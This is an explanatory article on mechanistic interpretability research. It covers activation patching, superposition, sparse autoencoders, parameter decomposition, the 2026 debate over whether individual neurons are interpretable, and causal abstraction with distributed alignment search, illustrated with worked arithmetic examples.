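# Mechanistic interpretability and the search for scalable, constructive explanations of neural networks

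## What a mechanistic explanation is

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by finding the algorithm it runs. Engineers choose the network's shape and a training procedure, but they don't write the algorithm themselves. The procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network produces the right outputs. Researchers then have to work out how the finished network gets from input to output, much as biologists do with an organism that nobody designed.

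For example, in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) further trained GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI language model, until it could add any three whole numbers from 1 to 10 without error. To get 14 from 2 + 7 + 5, the model might first add 2 and 7, 7 and 5, or 2 and 5, or it might combine all three numbers in one step. Testing it on more sums cannot show which procedure it uses, because all these procedures give the right total for every sum.

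Pîslar and colleagues looked inside the network and could find the three numbers separately through the fourth of its twelve layers. By the eleventh, only the total was left. Between those layers, no single order of addition fitted all the inputs. Starting with the first two numbers fitted best of the three possible orders, probably because the network processes its input from left to right and has no access to the third number while it processes the second. But that order also failed many of the tests, and Pîslar and colleagues concluded that the same layer holds different partial results for different inputs. Explanations in this field usually work for some inputs and fail for others.

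### Inside a transformer

GPT-2-small is a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. Its roughly 117 million weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the network computes from the weights and a particular input, so they change with the input.

Text enters the network as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols. For each token the network keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, which is 768 numbers long in GPT-2-small. The prompt "X+Y+Z=" has six tokens, so the network represents it with 4,608 numbers at any given depth. The network is a stack of layers, each of which reads these vectors and adds its own results to them. Each layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between tokens, and in language models of this kind only from earlier tokens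 to later ones. MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks transform the vector of one token at a time, and their individual units are called neurons. After the last layer, the network converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

An experiment in *All for One* (2025) gives a rough idea of how this division of labour works in arithmetic. The experimenters blocked attention between tokens in the early layers of Llama-3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, so that it had to process each token on its own. They then let the last token draw on the others for a few layers before cutting it off again. The model still did well on sums of the form A+B+C when the initial block covered almost half of its layers and the last token could draw on the others in only two. Two layers of transfer are thus enough for this task, though the unrestricted model may well spread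 the transfer over more.

### From saliency maps to circuits

Around 2020, the dominant way to explain an image classifier was the saliency map, a picture that highlights the pixels with the most influence on the output. For a photograph of a car, a saliency map may highlight the wheels, but it does not show how the network gets from wheels to "car". Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish a different kind of work from saliency maps, as Saphra and Wiegreffe recount in *Mechanistic?* (2024).

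In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) tried to read such steps from the weights of InceptionV1, an image classifier. One of its neurons responds to cars. This neuron takes input from units that detect windows and units that detect wheels, and its weights make it respond to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. Window, wheel and car are features, which are properties of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction in the space of activations (a particular weighted combination of neurons). Features and the weights that connect them form a circuit. Later researchers use "circuit" more loosely, for any subset of a network's components and connections that they believe carries out some behaviour.

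A mechanism is the computation that a circuit carries out, and several circuits may carry out the same one. For example, "add the first two numbers, then add the third" describes a mechanism. The heads and MLP blocks that do this in GPT-2-small would be a circuit, and another network could do it with different parts.

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues made three claims that they called speculative: features are the basic units of neural networks, features connect into circuits that people can study rigorously, and similar features and circuits form in different networks. They had only anecdotal evidence for the third claim, but better evidence for individual features. They identified a family of neurons that detect curves, worked out from the weights how the network builds them, and then set all the weights of such a detector by hand. The hand-made version behaved much like the original,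 which would be hard to achieve with a wrong explanation of how the detector works.

Two of their other findings matter for later work. First, some neurons respond to several unrelated things, such as one that fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues attribute this to superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. Second, some circuits process different cases of the same thing separately. InceptionV1 recognises dog heads through two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. These pathways inhibit each other over several layers before the network merges them, so a single description of a "dog-head detector" would leave out how the network handles each case.

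The complaint about saliency maps extends to other older methods. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) considers a hypothetical network that adds x and y at one location and brings in z afterwards. Attribution methods, which include saliency maps, would give that location a single number for its contribution to the output. One can't tell from that number what the location holds or what the network combines it with. Researchers also commonly use probes, which are small models trained to read some property off the activations. A probe might well find x + y at that location. But probes can also succeed on information that the network never uses, and Geiger and colleagues constructed a network in which this happens. Researchers therefore have to change an activation to learn whether it affects the output.

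### Activation patching

The standard way to change an activation is activation patching, in which researchers replace its value during one run of the network with its value from another run and observe the effect on the output. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes the procedure using a pair of prompts.

In the clean run, the model receives the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it should complete with "Paris", and the experimenter saves the activations of the model's components. In the corrupted run, the prompt is changed to "The Colosseum is in", and the experimenter records the output, which should now favour "Rome". In the patched run, the model receives the Colosseum prompt again, but the experimenter replaces the activation of one component, such as an attention head, with its activation from the clean run. The rest of the network then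 runs as usual. If "Paris" becomes much more probable than in the corrupted run, that component's clean activation carried something the model needs to answer "Paris".

A convenient measure of the effect is the share of the original performance that the patch restores:

$$\text{restored share} = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{corrupted}}}{s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where *s* is the model's score on the clean prompt's answer. Suppose "Paris" has a probability of 0.82 in the clean run, 0.02 in the corrupted run and 0.42 in the patched run. The patch then restores 0.40 out of 0.80, or half. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count the letters in a word, applies this ratio to every layer and every token position in turn. The experimenters kept only prompt pairs whose clean and corrupted scores differ by more than 0.5. With a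 smaller gap the denominator shrinks and the ratio can swing wildly.

Patching also works in the opposite direction. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls the procedure above denoising and the reverse noising. Denoising shows what restores a behaviour, while noising pastes corrupted activations into the clean run to see what breaks it. Suppose two heads each carry the tower's location and either one suffices. Denoising either head brings "Paris" back, but noising either one changes nothing because the other still supplies the answer. An experimenter who used only noising might conclude that neither head matters. Such choices are one reason *Towards Best Practices* stresses how sensitive the results are to details of method.

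The technique has roots in causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for separating the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate variable from the rest. Jesse Vig and colleagues applied it to language models in 2020, with neurons and attention heads as the intermediate variables. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats such an analysis as a special case of comparing a network with a simple causal model of what the network computes.

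A successful patch locates information that matters, but it does not show what the network does with that information. The result has also been shown only for the pair of prompts in the experiment, and other landmarks or phrasings might depend on other heads.

### What counts as mechanistic

The term has spread since 2020. After Olah and others moved to the AI company Anthropic, a 2021 report from the group described the aim as reverse engineering, that is, recovering something like readable source code from a finished program. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four current uses of the term: research that makes causal claims about a network's internal steps, any research that looks at a network's internals, work by a particular community, and interpretability research in general. Probing, for example, existed long before the label, but many now count it as mechanistic, according to *Unboxing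 the Black Box* (2025). *What did “scheming” and “mech interp” mean pre-2023?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the older goal of reverse engineering is now called "ambitious mech interp".

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines mechanistic explanations more strictly, as those that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

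A model-level explanation covers only the neural network, not the software around it, such as search tools or the procedure that picks each next word. An ontic explanation refers to things that really exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of a pen that falls off a desk "because the aether pushed the bottle" and the bottle pushed the pen. This explanation gives causes and steps, but it isn't ontic because the aether doesn't exist. A causal-mechanistic explanation goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten atoms" mentions only real things but fails this requirement because it doesn't explain how the atoms make the cube heavy. Falsifiable means that some observation could prove the explanation wrong. Olah and colleagues had proposed a practical version of this in 2020: anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict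 what happens when its weights are edited.

Few published explanations give a chain without gaps. Induction heads are among the best-known discoveries in language models. These attention heads, after a text such as "ABABA", find an earlier "A" and use what followed it to help the model predict "B". Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that even induction heads cover only one link in the chain. A complete account would also have to explain how the model recognises the repeating pattern and how it turns the heads' output into a prediction.

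At the other extreme, one can always produce a complete chain by printing every multiplication and addition that the network performs on a given input. The printout amounts to a proof that this input leads to this output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that as an explanation of a sort, but a poor one, since it is neither short nor illuminating. They want a compressed account that is still true to the network. They call an account behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the network's as well. All three orders of adding 2, 7 and 5 are behaviourally faithful to GPT-2-small. Explanatory faithfulness is defined only over a stated range of inputs, so an account can be faithful for one set of sums and wrong for another.

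### Precise, constructive and scalable

Researchers commonly test an explanation on many pairs of inputs and report a single figure, such as interchange intervention accuracy. This is the share of swaps between two inputs after which the network's output matches the explanation's prediction. Pîslar and colleagues ask how to interpret a score of 70 per cent, since the score alone doesn't show whether the explanation is mostly right or is thoroughly misleading and succeeds for other reasons.

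Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, respond to this problem by grouping inputs according to whether an explanation passes such tests on them. They suggest that this is a useful step toward "more precise, constructive, and scalable" mechanistic interpretability. Each of these three qualities needs separate evidence.

Here, an explanation is precise if it states which inputs it holds for. The claim "the network adds the first two numbers first" is vague if it is true for 70 per cent of sums and nobody knows which ones. Adding a rule that identifies sums where it holds makes the claim precise, even if the rule covers only half of all sums.

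A method is constructive when it shows researchers how to improve an explanation. Li and colleagues describe existing practice as largely evaluative, meaning that it can show that a hypothesis is imperfect but not what to change. Under a constructive method, the hypothesis's failures would show what it left out, for instance a variable.

"Scalable" is the loosest of the three terms, and Li and colleagues do not define it. A reasonable reading is that the computation and human labour a method requires stay manageable as models and tasks grow. Labour has been a difficulty from the start. Olah and colleagues spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons and thought they had understood only a small part of a single vision model. The largest network Li and colleagues experiment on is Llama-3.1-8B, which has eight billion weights, but they test only simple hypotheses on it and on the other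 networks, mostly with a single intermediate variable. They leave richer tasks, larger sets of inputs and explanations with several interacting variables to future work.

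## Choosing the units of an explanation

Before researchers can say what a network computes, they have to decide which of its parts to describe. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, the experimenter replaced the activation of an attention head, but could also have replaced the activation of a single neuron, one direction in the residual stream, or the whole vector at a token. An explanation is readable only if people can describe what each of its parts does. Researchers have mostly looked for such parts among the network's neurons, features that a second network learns from the activations, and pieces of the weight matrices.

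### Why neurons looked unusable

Neurons are the simplest unit to choose because the network is already divided into them. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to both cats and cars. A circuit diagram that includes this neuron is hard to read because the neuron's activation alone doesn't show whether the network has detected a cat or a car.

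Neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls two results from 2023. In a small one-layer language model that Anthropic studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, which meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found that only about 1.7 per cent of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

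The leading explanation was superposition, in which features can outnumber neurons because their directions overlap. Two neurons and three features are enough to show how this could work. The activations of two neurons are points in a plane, where three directions can't all be at right angles to each other. They can, however, be 120 degrees apart:

$$a = (1,\ 0), \qquad b = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad c = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

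The network writes a feature by adding its direction to the activations. It reads a feature by taking the dot product with the same direction, which means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. If only *a* is present, the activations are (1, 0), and the readings are 1 for *a* and −0.5 for each of the others. A unit that turns negative numbers into zero then recovers all three values exactly. If *a* and *b* are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and *a* and *b* each read 0.5, half their true strength. If all three are present, they cancel out and every reading is 0. The scheme is therefore useful only when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. It also makes neurons hard to interpret, because the first neuron takes a nonzero value for each of the three features.

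Polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition, though. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three other ways they can arise: features that are at right angles to each other but not aligned with the neurons, features that the network represents nonlinearly, and compositional representations that have no separate features. As an example of the first, two features with directions (0.7, 0.7) and (−0.7, 0.7) fit into two neurons without interference, yet both neurons respond to both features. A researcher can separate these features just by rotating the axes.

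### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If the features are directions in activation space, someone has to find those directions. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In its basic form it has an encoder, a decoder and a loss that training makes as small as possible:

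$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b$$

$$\text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The encoder takes an activation vector *x* and computes a strength *f<sub>i</sub>* for every feature in the dictionary, which has many more features than *x* has numbers. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction, which is one column of *W*<sub>dec</sub>, and adds the results to reconstruct *x*. The SAE also learns the constant offset vectors *b* and *b*<sub>enc</sub>.

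The first term of the loss penalises differences between the reconstruction and the original. This term alone would not pick out sensible features. In the example with three directions, *a*, *b* and *c* sum to zero, so the strengths (1, 0, 0) and (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) both reconstruct the point (1, 0) perfectly. The second term penalises the total strength, which is 1 in the first case and 2.5 in the second, so training favours the description with a single feature. The constant λ sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up for sparsity. Researchers then read the texts or look at the images that activate each feature and try to name it.

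*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) found curve detectors that studying one neuron at a time had missed, filling gaps left by the model's known curve detectors. The SAEs also split some polysemantic neurons into features that were easier to interpret.

But SAEs have several known faults, the most serious of which is reconstruction error. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that replacing the activations at a single layer of a language model with an SAE's reconstruction usually made the model as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Leo Gao, who has built some of the largest SAEs, basically agreed with this measure of the damage, but added that SAEs should also be judged by how well people can explain their features. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind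 agreed too, but noted that the conversion into computing power is difficult. Whatever the exact figure, the features leave out part of what the network uses. Researchers who trace circuits through SAEs often add the missing part back as an "error term", which they can't interpret.

The features can also depend on the SAE as much as on the network. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary breaks one feature into several narrower ones, so the number of features depends partly on the researcher's choice of dictionary size. In feature absorption, a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for words that begin with S and another for the word "short". Since "short" always begins with S, the SAE can lower its sparsity penalty by leaving the general feature off whenever "short" appears. The general feature then looks like a detector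 for an initial S but has exceptions that are hard to guess from its name.

An SAE describes the activations at one point in a network, but not how the network computes the next activations from them. Transcoders address this for MLP blocks. A transcoder learns to predict a block's output from its input, using a much wider hidden layer in which few units are active at once. Researchers can then use the transcoder's fixed weights to trace a feature through the block. Anthropic bases its attribution graphs for larger models on cross-layer transcoders, in which one feature can contribute to several later layers.

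### Taking the weights apart

A transcoder imitates an MLP block with a different kind of function. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that this makes it hard to relate the transcoder's features to the weights that do the actual computing. That in turn makes it hard to know which weights to edit for a desired change, or how the network will behave on unfamiliar inputs.

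Even if the features were perfect, the connections between them could be misleading. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) consider features that communicate through the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are features. In the example above, a unit that reads *a* also picks up −0.5 for every *b*, whether or not that connection is useful to the network. In a real network, a strong connection can join two features that never occur together, and a researcher reading the weights may mistake it for part of a circuit. Turner and colleagues call such connections interference weights.

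Parameter decomposition starts from the weights themselves. The version that Bushnaq and colleagues developed at Goodfire, an interpretability company, is called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). It writes each weight matrix *W* as a sum of very simple matrices, called subcomponents, plus a remainder:

$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each subcomponent reads the strength of one direction, *V<sub>c</sub>*, in the incoming vector and writes a proportional amount of another direction, *U<sub>c</sub>*. There may be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can also handle computations on features in superposition. The remainder Δ makes the pieces add up to exactly the original weights, and training keeps Δ small.

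A matrix can be split up like this in infinitely many ways. VPD looks for a split in which each input needs only a few subcomponents. A separate network estimates a causal importance *g<sub>c</sub>* between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent at each token. A value of 0 means that removing some or all of the subcomponent doesn't change the output, and a value of 1 means that it has to stay. To check these estimates, VPD scales every subcomponent by a factor between *g<sub>c</sub>* and 1 and compares the network's output with the original. It picks some of these factors at random and others adversarially, by searching for the combination that changes the output most.

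The adversarial search can detect subcomponents that the network uses but that cancel each other out by pushing the output in opposite directions. Removing two such subcomponents together changes nothing, so a method that removes all the "unimportant" parts at once would wrongly treat both as unused, even though removing only one would change the output. Besides the terms for random damage, adversarial damage and the size of the remainder, the training objective has two penalties that favour simple explanations. One grows with the total importance of the subcomponents, so that each input uses few of them. The other adds a small extra penalty for subcomponents that many inputs need, which encourages separate subcomponents for unrelated computations.

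Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They allowed up to 38,912 subcomponents across 24 matrices. About 10,000 of these subcomponents were used, with an average of 205 active at each token. Many were easy to interpret. Some spanned several attention heads, which suggests that a single head may be the wrong unit for some computations. Bushnaq and colleagues also used what they learned about the subcomponents to edit by hand how the model predicts emoticons, and the edit had the effect they expected.

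The decomposition is still far from exact. With all its subcomponents switched on, the decomposed model predicts text about as well as the original did after 82 per cent of its training. This falls to 12 per cent if only the subcomponents with some causal importance stay on. Bushnaq and colleagues cite 10 per cent for an SAE with 16 million features in just one layer of GPT-4, though they warn that the two models may not be comparable. The decomposition also does worse on the adversarial test as the search gets longer. The KL divergence between its outputs and the original's was 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160. Deleting every weight matrix gives about 67. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition needn't withstand every such attack, but this one clearly does not find a set of parts that one can safely ignore in any combination.

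When Bushnaq and colleagues trained each method in its standard way, VPD was clearly better than transcoders at reconstructing the model for a given number of active parts. That lead disappeared when they trained the methods on matching objectives, although VPD performed better on objectives it hadn't been trained on. They also saw signs that some subcomponents do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the number they read is positive or negative. So polysemanticity can return even in units designed to avoid it.

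### Training a network to have readable parts

*Weight sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers trained language models in which most weights have to be zero, instead of taking an ordinary network apart. As a result, each neuron has only a few connections. For each of several simple tasks, the researchers then removed as many parts as they could while the model could still do the task, fixing the activation of each removed part at its average value. The remaining circuit was small enough for people to understand.

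Training a sparse model makes the choice of units easier, since a neuron with few connections is less able to combine unrelated functions. But the explanation is of a specially trained model, and the OpenAI researchers do not expect to train the most capable models this way. They hope eventually to train a moderate-sized model, perhaps as capable as GPT-3, that people can understand completely. They have only preliminary results on using a sparse model to explain an existing ordinary model.

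### The return to neurons

In 2026 several groups argued that the field had given up on ordinary neurons too early. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence. Earlier comparisons between SAEs and "neurons" had used the output that an MLP block adds to the residual stream, in which the block's neurons are already mixed together. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations of the neurons themselves. Features are more likely to line up with individual neurons than with the coordinates of the block's output, because a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately.

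They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", which should continue with "does", not "do". They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the model's preference for the correct verb. To measure faithfulness, they kept the highest-scoring neurons, fixed all others at their average activation and measured how much of the preference survived. They also removed only the chosen neurons to see whether the preference vanished. Circuits of neurons were about a hundred times smaller than equally good circuits built from the block's outputs. With a better method of estimating contributions, roughly 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests, which is close to the number of SAE features needed.

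Arora and colleagues also asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their method found 257 important neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model answer with capitals of other states, but suppressing the "state" group did not change its top answer. In a set of 50 such questions, they could usually switch the model's answer from the capital to the state by changing a single neuron. They concede, however, that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

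Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). He had worked with Olah on InceptionV1, and now argues that they misread it. The original example of superposition was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, supposedly so that later neurons could recover it. According to Cammarata, no later neuron uses that combination, and he knows of no other published example of such a circuit. He also reinterprets the cat-and-car neuron as responding to a V shape that cat faces and the fronts of cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review.

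Cammarata's strongest evidence comes from retraining the network. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. He made the kind of architectural changes that engineers have since adopted to help deep layers learn, but kept the model's size and training data the same. In the new version, he considers 99 to 100 per cent of last-layer neurons easily interpretable. If a shortage of neurons had caused the mixing, these changes should not have helped, because the new network was no larger. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, while larger versions had separate neurons for different kinds of car.

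Cammarata proposes that most of the remaining polysemanticity comes from a process he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one job and takes on related ones during training. In a language model, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its jobs were unrelated. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He estimates that about 90 per cent of these halves have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

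Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and says the percentages depend on what one counts as "one thing". This is a weakness, since a determined researcher can find something in common between almost any two things, including cats and cars. A description is more convincing if it predicts when a neuron will fire. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper that Cammarata co-wrote, tests this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and a second model used it to judge whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternatives were random texts, though these are easy to rule out for a neuron with a narrow topic. In a harder test, the second model predicted strong activations token by token. Replacing the real values with its predictions repaired 73 per cent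 of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. Tigges and colleagues still found some neurons to be genuinely polysemantic.

Other researchers disagree about how much this changes. Christopher Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Nanda found it interesting but said it didn't significantly change his view of the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings. The curve detectors that SAEs found in InceptionV1 also suggest that studying neurons one by one misses some features, even if superposition isn't the reason.

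The most detailed reply concerns model size. Tigges and colleagues had switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neurons in a large part of their model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. Their model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of many separate MLP blocks, and they left one block that processes every token intact. In the LessWrong post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same 2.9 per cent rise in 23 open models and counted the neurons each one needed. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number, so readable neurons alone would not make a large model readable. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

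The choice of texts also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts the Goodfire results are based on, and suggests trying the same methods on gibberish, prompts designed to bypass safety training, and patterns the model must learn from the prompt itself. Researchers most want to explain unexpected behaviour, which ordinary text may rarely trigger.

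A neuron with several functions may still be a usable unit of explanation if it performs only one at a time. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes the same contribution, "John", for two unrelated kinds of prompt: those about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and those about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases.

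Superposition may also occur in only some parts of a network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like it in the residual stream, where many features share limited space, but not among the neurons of MLP blocks. Linsefors, who also worked on VPD, notes that VPD found fewer subcomponents in use in the MLP blocks than there are neurons. That count is informative only if VPD separated the jobs properly, which is in some doubt because some subcomponents seem to do two jobs.

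### What goes wrong with the wrong units

Researchers often discover a poor choice of units only when they test an explanation, and they can then mistake it for a fault in the explanation itself. For example, let A and B be the two features with directions (0.7, 0.7) and (−0.7, 0.7), and suppose the network's output depends only on A. A researcher who believes that the first neuron carries A tests this by copying that neuron's activation from one input into another. If the first input contains only A and the second only B, the second input's activations change from (−0.7, 0.7) to (0.7, 0.7). The network then detects A, and the test succeeds. But if the first input contains both features, its activations are (0, 1.4). Copying the 0 into an input with neither feature changes nothing, so the test fails.

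The network does the same thing every time, but over many pairs of inputs the researcher would get a middling score and might conclude that it detects A in some cases and does something else in others. The researcher would see that the network is consistent by copying the strength of the direction (0.7, 0.7) instead of one neuron's activation. A feature with absorbed exceptions could mislead in a similar way, since a test would fail on "short" for a reason unrelated to how the network handles other words.

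Units can also look meaningful when they are not. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that methods such as SAEs, probes and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. Researchers can guard against such false findings by applying the same method to an untrained copy of their network. If the units found there look just as meaningful, the labels given to the trained network's units are not evidence of what it has learned.

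## Stating a hypothesis and testing it by swapping activations

Copying an activation from a network's run on one input into its run on another tests an explanation only if the researcher has said beforehand what the network should then output. Causal abstraction is a framework for making such predictions. Researchers write the supposed algorithm as a small causal model and claim that certain activations carry its variables. They then check whether changing those activations affects the network the same way that changing the variables affects the model.

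### A hypothesis as a causal model

A causal model consists of variables and rules for computing some of them from others. Pîslar and colleagues wrote the hypothesis that GPT-2-small starts with the first two numbers as

$$P = X + Y, \qquad O = P + Z$$

where *P* is an intermediate variable and *O* is the output. This is a high-level hypothesis. They wrote six others in the same form, in which *P* is one of the three numbers, the sum of a different pair, or the sum of all three.

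The hypothesis becomes a claim about the network only when researchers add an alignment map, which assigns each variable to the part of the network that is supposed to carry it. For example, the map might assign *P* to a particular set of directions in the residual stream after layer 7.

An interchange intervention tests the two claims together, using a base input and a source input. If the base is 1 + 2 + 3 and the source is 4 + 5 + 6, then *P* in the causal model is 3 for the base and 9 for the source. Changing *P* to 9 in the base while keeping *Z* at 3 gives an output of 9 + 3 = 12. The experimenter makes the same change in the network by running it on the base input and replacing the activations that supposedly carry *P* with those from the source run. The swap succeeds if the network outputs 12, which is unlikely to happen by accident because 12 is the right answer to neither sum.

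This swap has a weakness, however. Each number in the source is 3 higher than its counterpart in the base, so moving any two of them adds 6 to the total. An output of 12 therefore can't show which pair the activations carry. The source 7 + 1 + 5 does distinguish all seven hypotheses:

| What *P* holds | Predicted output, source 4 + 5 + 6 | Predicted output, source 7 + 1 + 5 |
|---|---|---|
| X + Y | 12 | 11 |
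| Y + Z | 12 | 7 |
| X + Z | 12 | 14 |
| X | 9 | 12 |
| Y | 9 | 5 |
| Z | 9 | 8 |
| X + Y + Z | 15 | 13 |

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give the condition that a perfect explanation must meet. For every input *x* and every intervention *i* on the network,

$$\tau\big(N_{i}(x)\big) = H_{\tau(i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

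Here *N* is the network, *H* is the hypothesis, and τ translates the network's activations into values of the hypothesis's variables. On the left, the experimenter intervenes on the network and then translates the result. On the right, the experimenter translates first and then intervenes on the hypothesis. If the two sides are always equal, *H* is a causal abstraction of *N*.

Nobody can try every possible setting of the activations. Interchange interventions use only values that real inputs produce, which also saves researchers from having to spell out τ for the intermediate variables. If the alignment map is right, the activations from 4 + 5 + 6 must mean *P* = 9, because that is the value of *P* for this input. In practice researchers also compare only the final outputs, so the formula for interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is

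$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(b,\,s) \in D} \mathbb{1}\big[\, N_{P \leftarrow s}(b) = H_{P \leftarrow s}(b)\, \big]$$

*D* is a set of pairs, each made up of a base input *b* and a source input *s*. The subscript *P* ← *s* means that *P*, or the activations said to carry it, takes its value from the source. The bracket is 1 if the outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. The addition task has 1,000 possible inputs, so there are a million ordered pairs.

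### Distributed alignment search

Researchers at first had to guess which alignment maps to test. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that a wrong guess can lead them to miss real causal structure. They could also search through groups of neurons by brute force, but this takes a lot of computation and works only if each variable has its own separate neurons.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the second problem with a network of two neurons. It receives two numbers *p* and *q*, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its neurons compute

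$$h_1 = 0.94p - 0.34q, \qquad h_2 = 0.34p + 0.94q$$

and it answers "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8. It gets all four cases right. Suppose a researcher thinks that the first neuron carries *p* and the second carries *q*. With base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), the swap should change *p* to 1 and the answer to "true". But copying the first neuron's activation gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still answers "false".

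The hypothesis is right, but the alignment map is wrong because the network's formulas rotate the point (*p*, *q*) by 20 degrees, so each neuron mixes the two inputs. If the researcher rotates the activations back by 20 degrees, copies the first coordinate and then rotates the result forward again, the neurons become 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, and the network outputs "true" as predicted.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation automatically:

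1. The researcher chooses a place in the network, such as the residual stream after one layer, and the number of dimensions *k* that the variable may occupy there.
2. The program runs the base and the source, and rotates both activation vectors with the same matrix, which is random at first.
3. It replaces the first *k* coordinates of the base's rotated vector with those of the source.
4. It rotates the result back and lets the network finish its run.
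5. It compares the output with the hypothesis's prediction and adjusts the rotation slightly to make that prediction more probable.

The program repeats this for many pairs. Only the rotation changes, while the network's weights and the hypothesis stay fixed. If the *k* rows of a matrix *R* are the directions to be swapped, the new activation vector is

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + R^\top \big( R\,h_{\text{source}} - R\,h_{\text{base}} \big)$$

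The other coordinates keep their values from the base. In the example *P* = *X* + *Y*, they still have to supply *Z*. If the hypothesis has a variable for everything that matters, some coordinates may be left over. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) assigns these to a subspace with no effect on behaviour.

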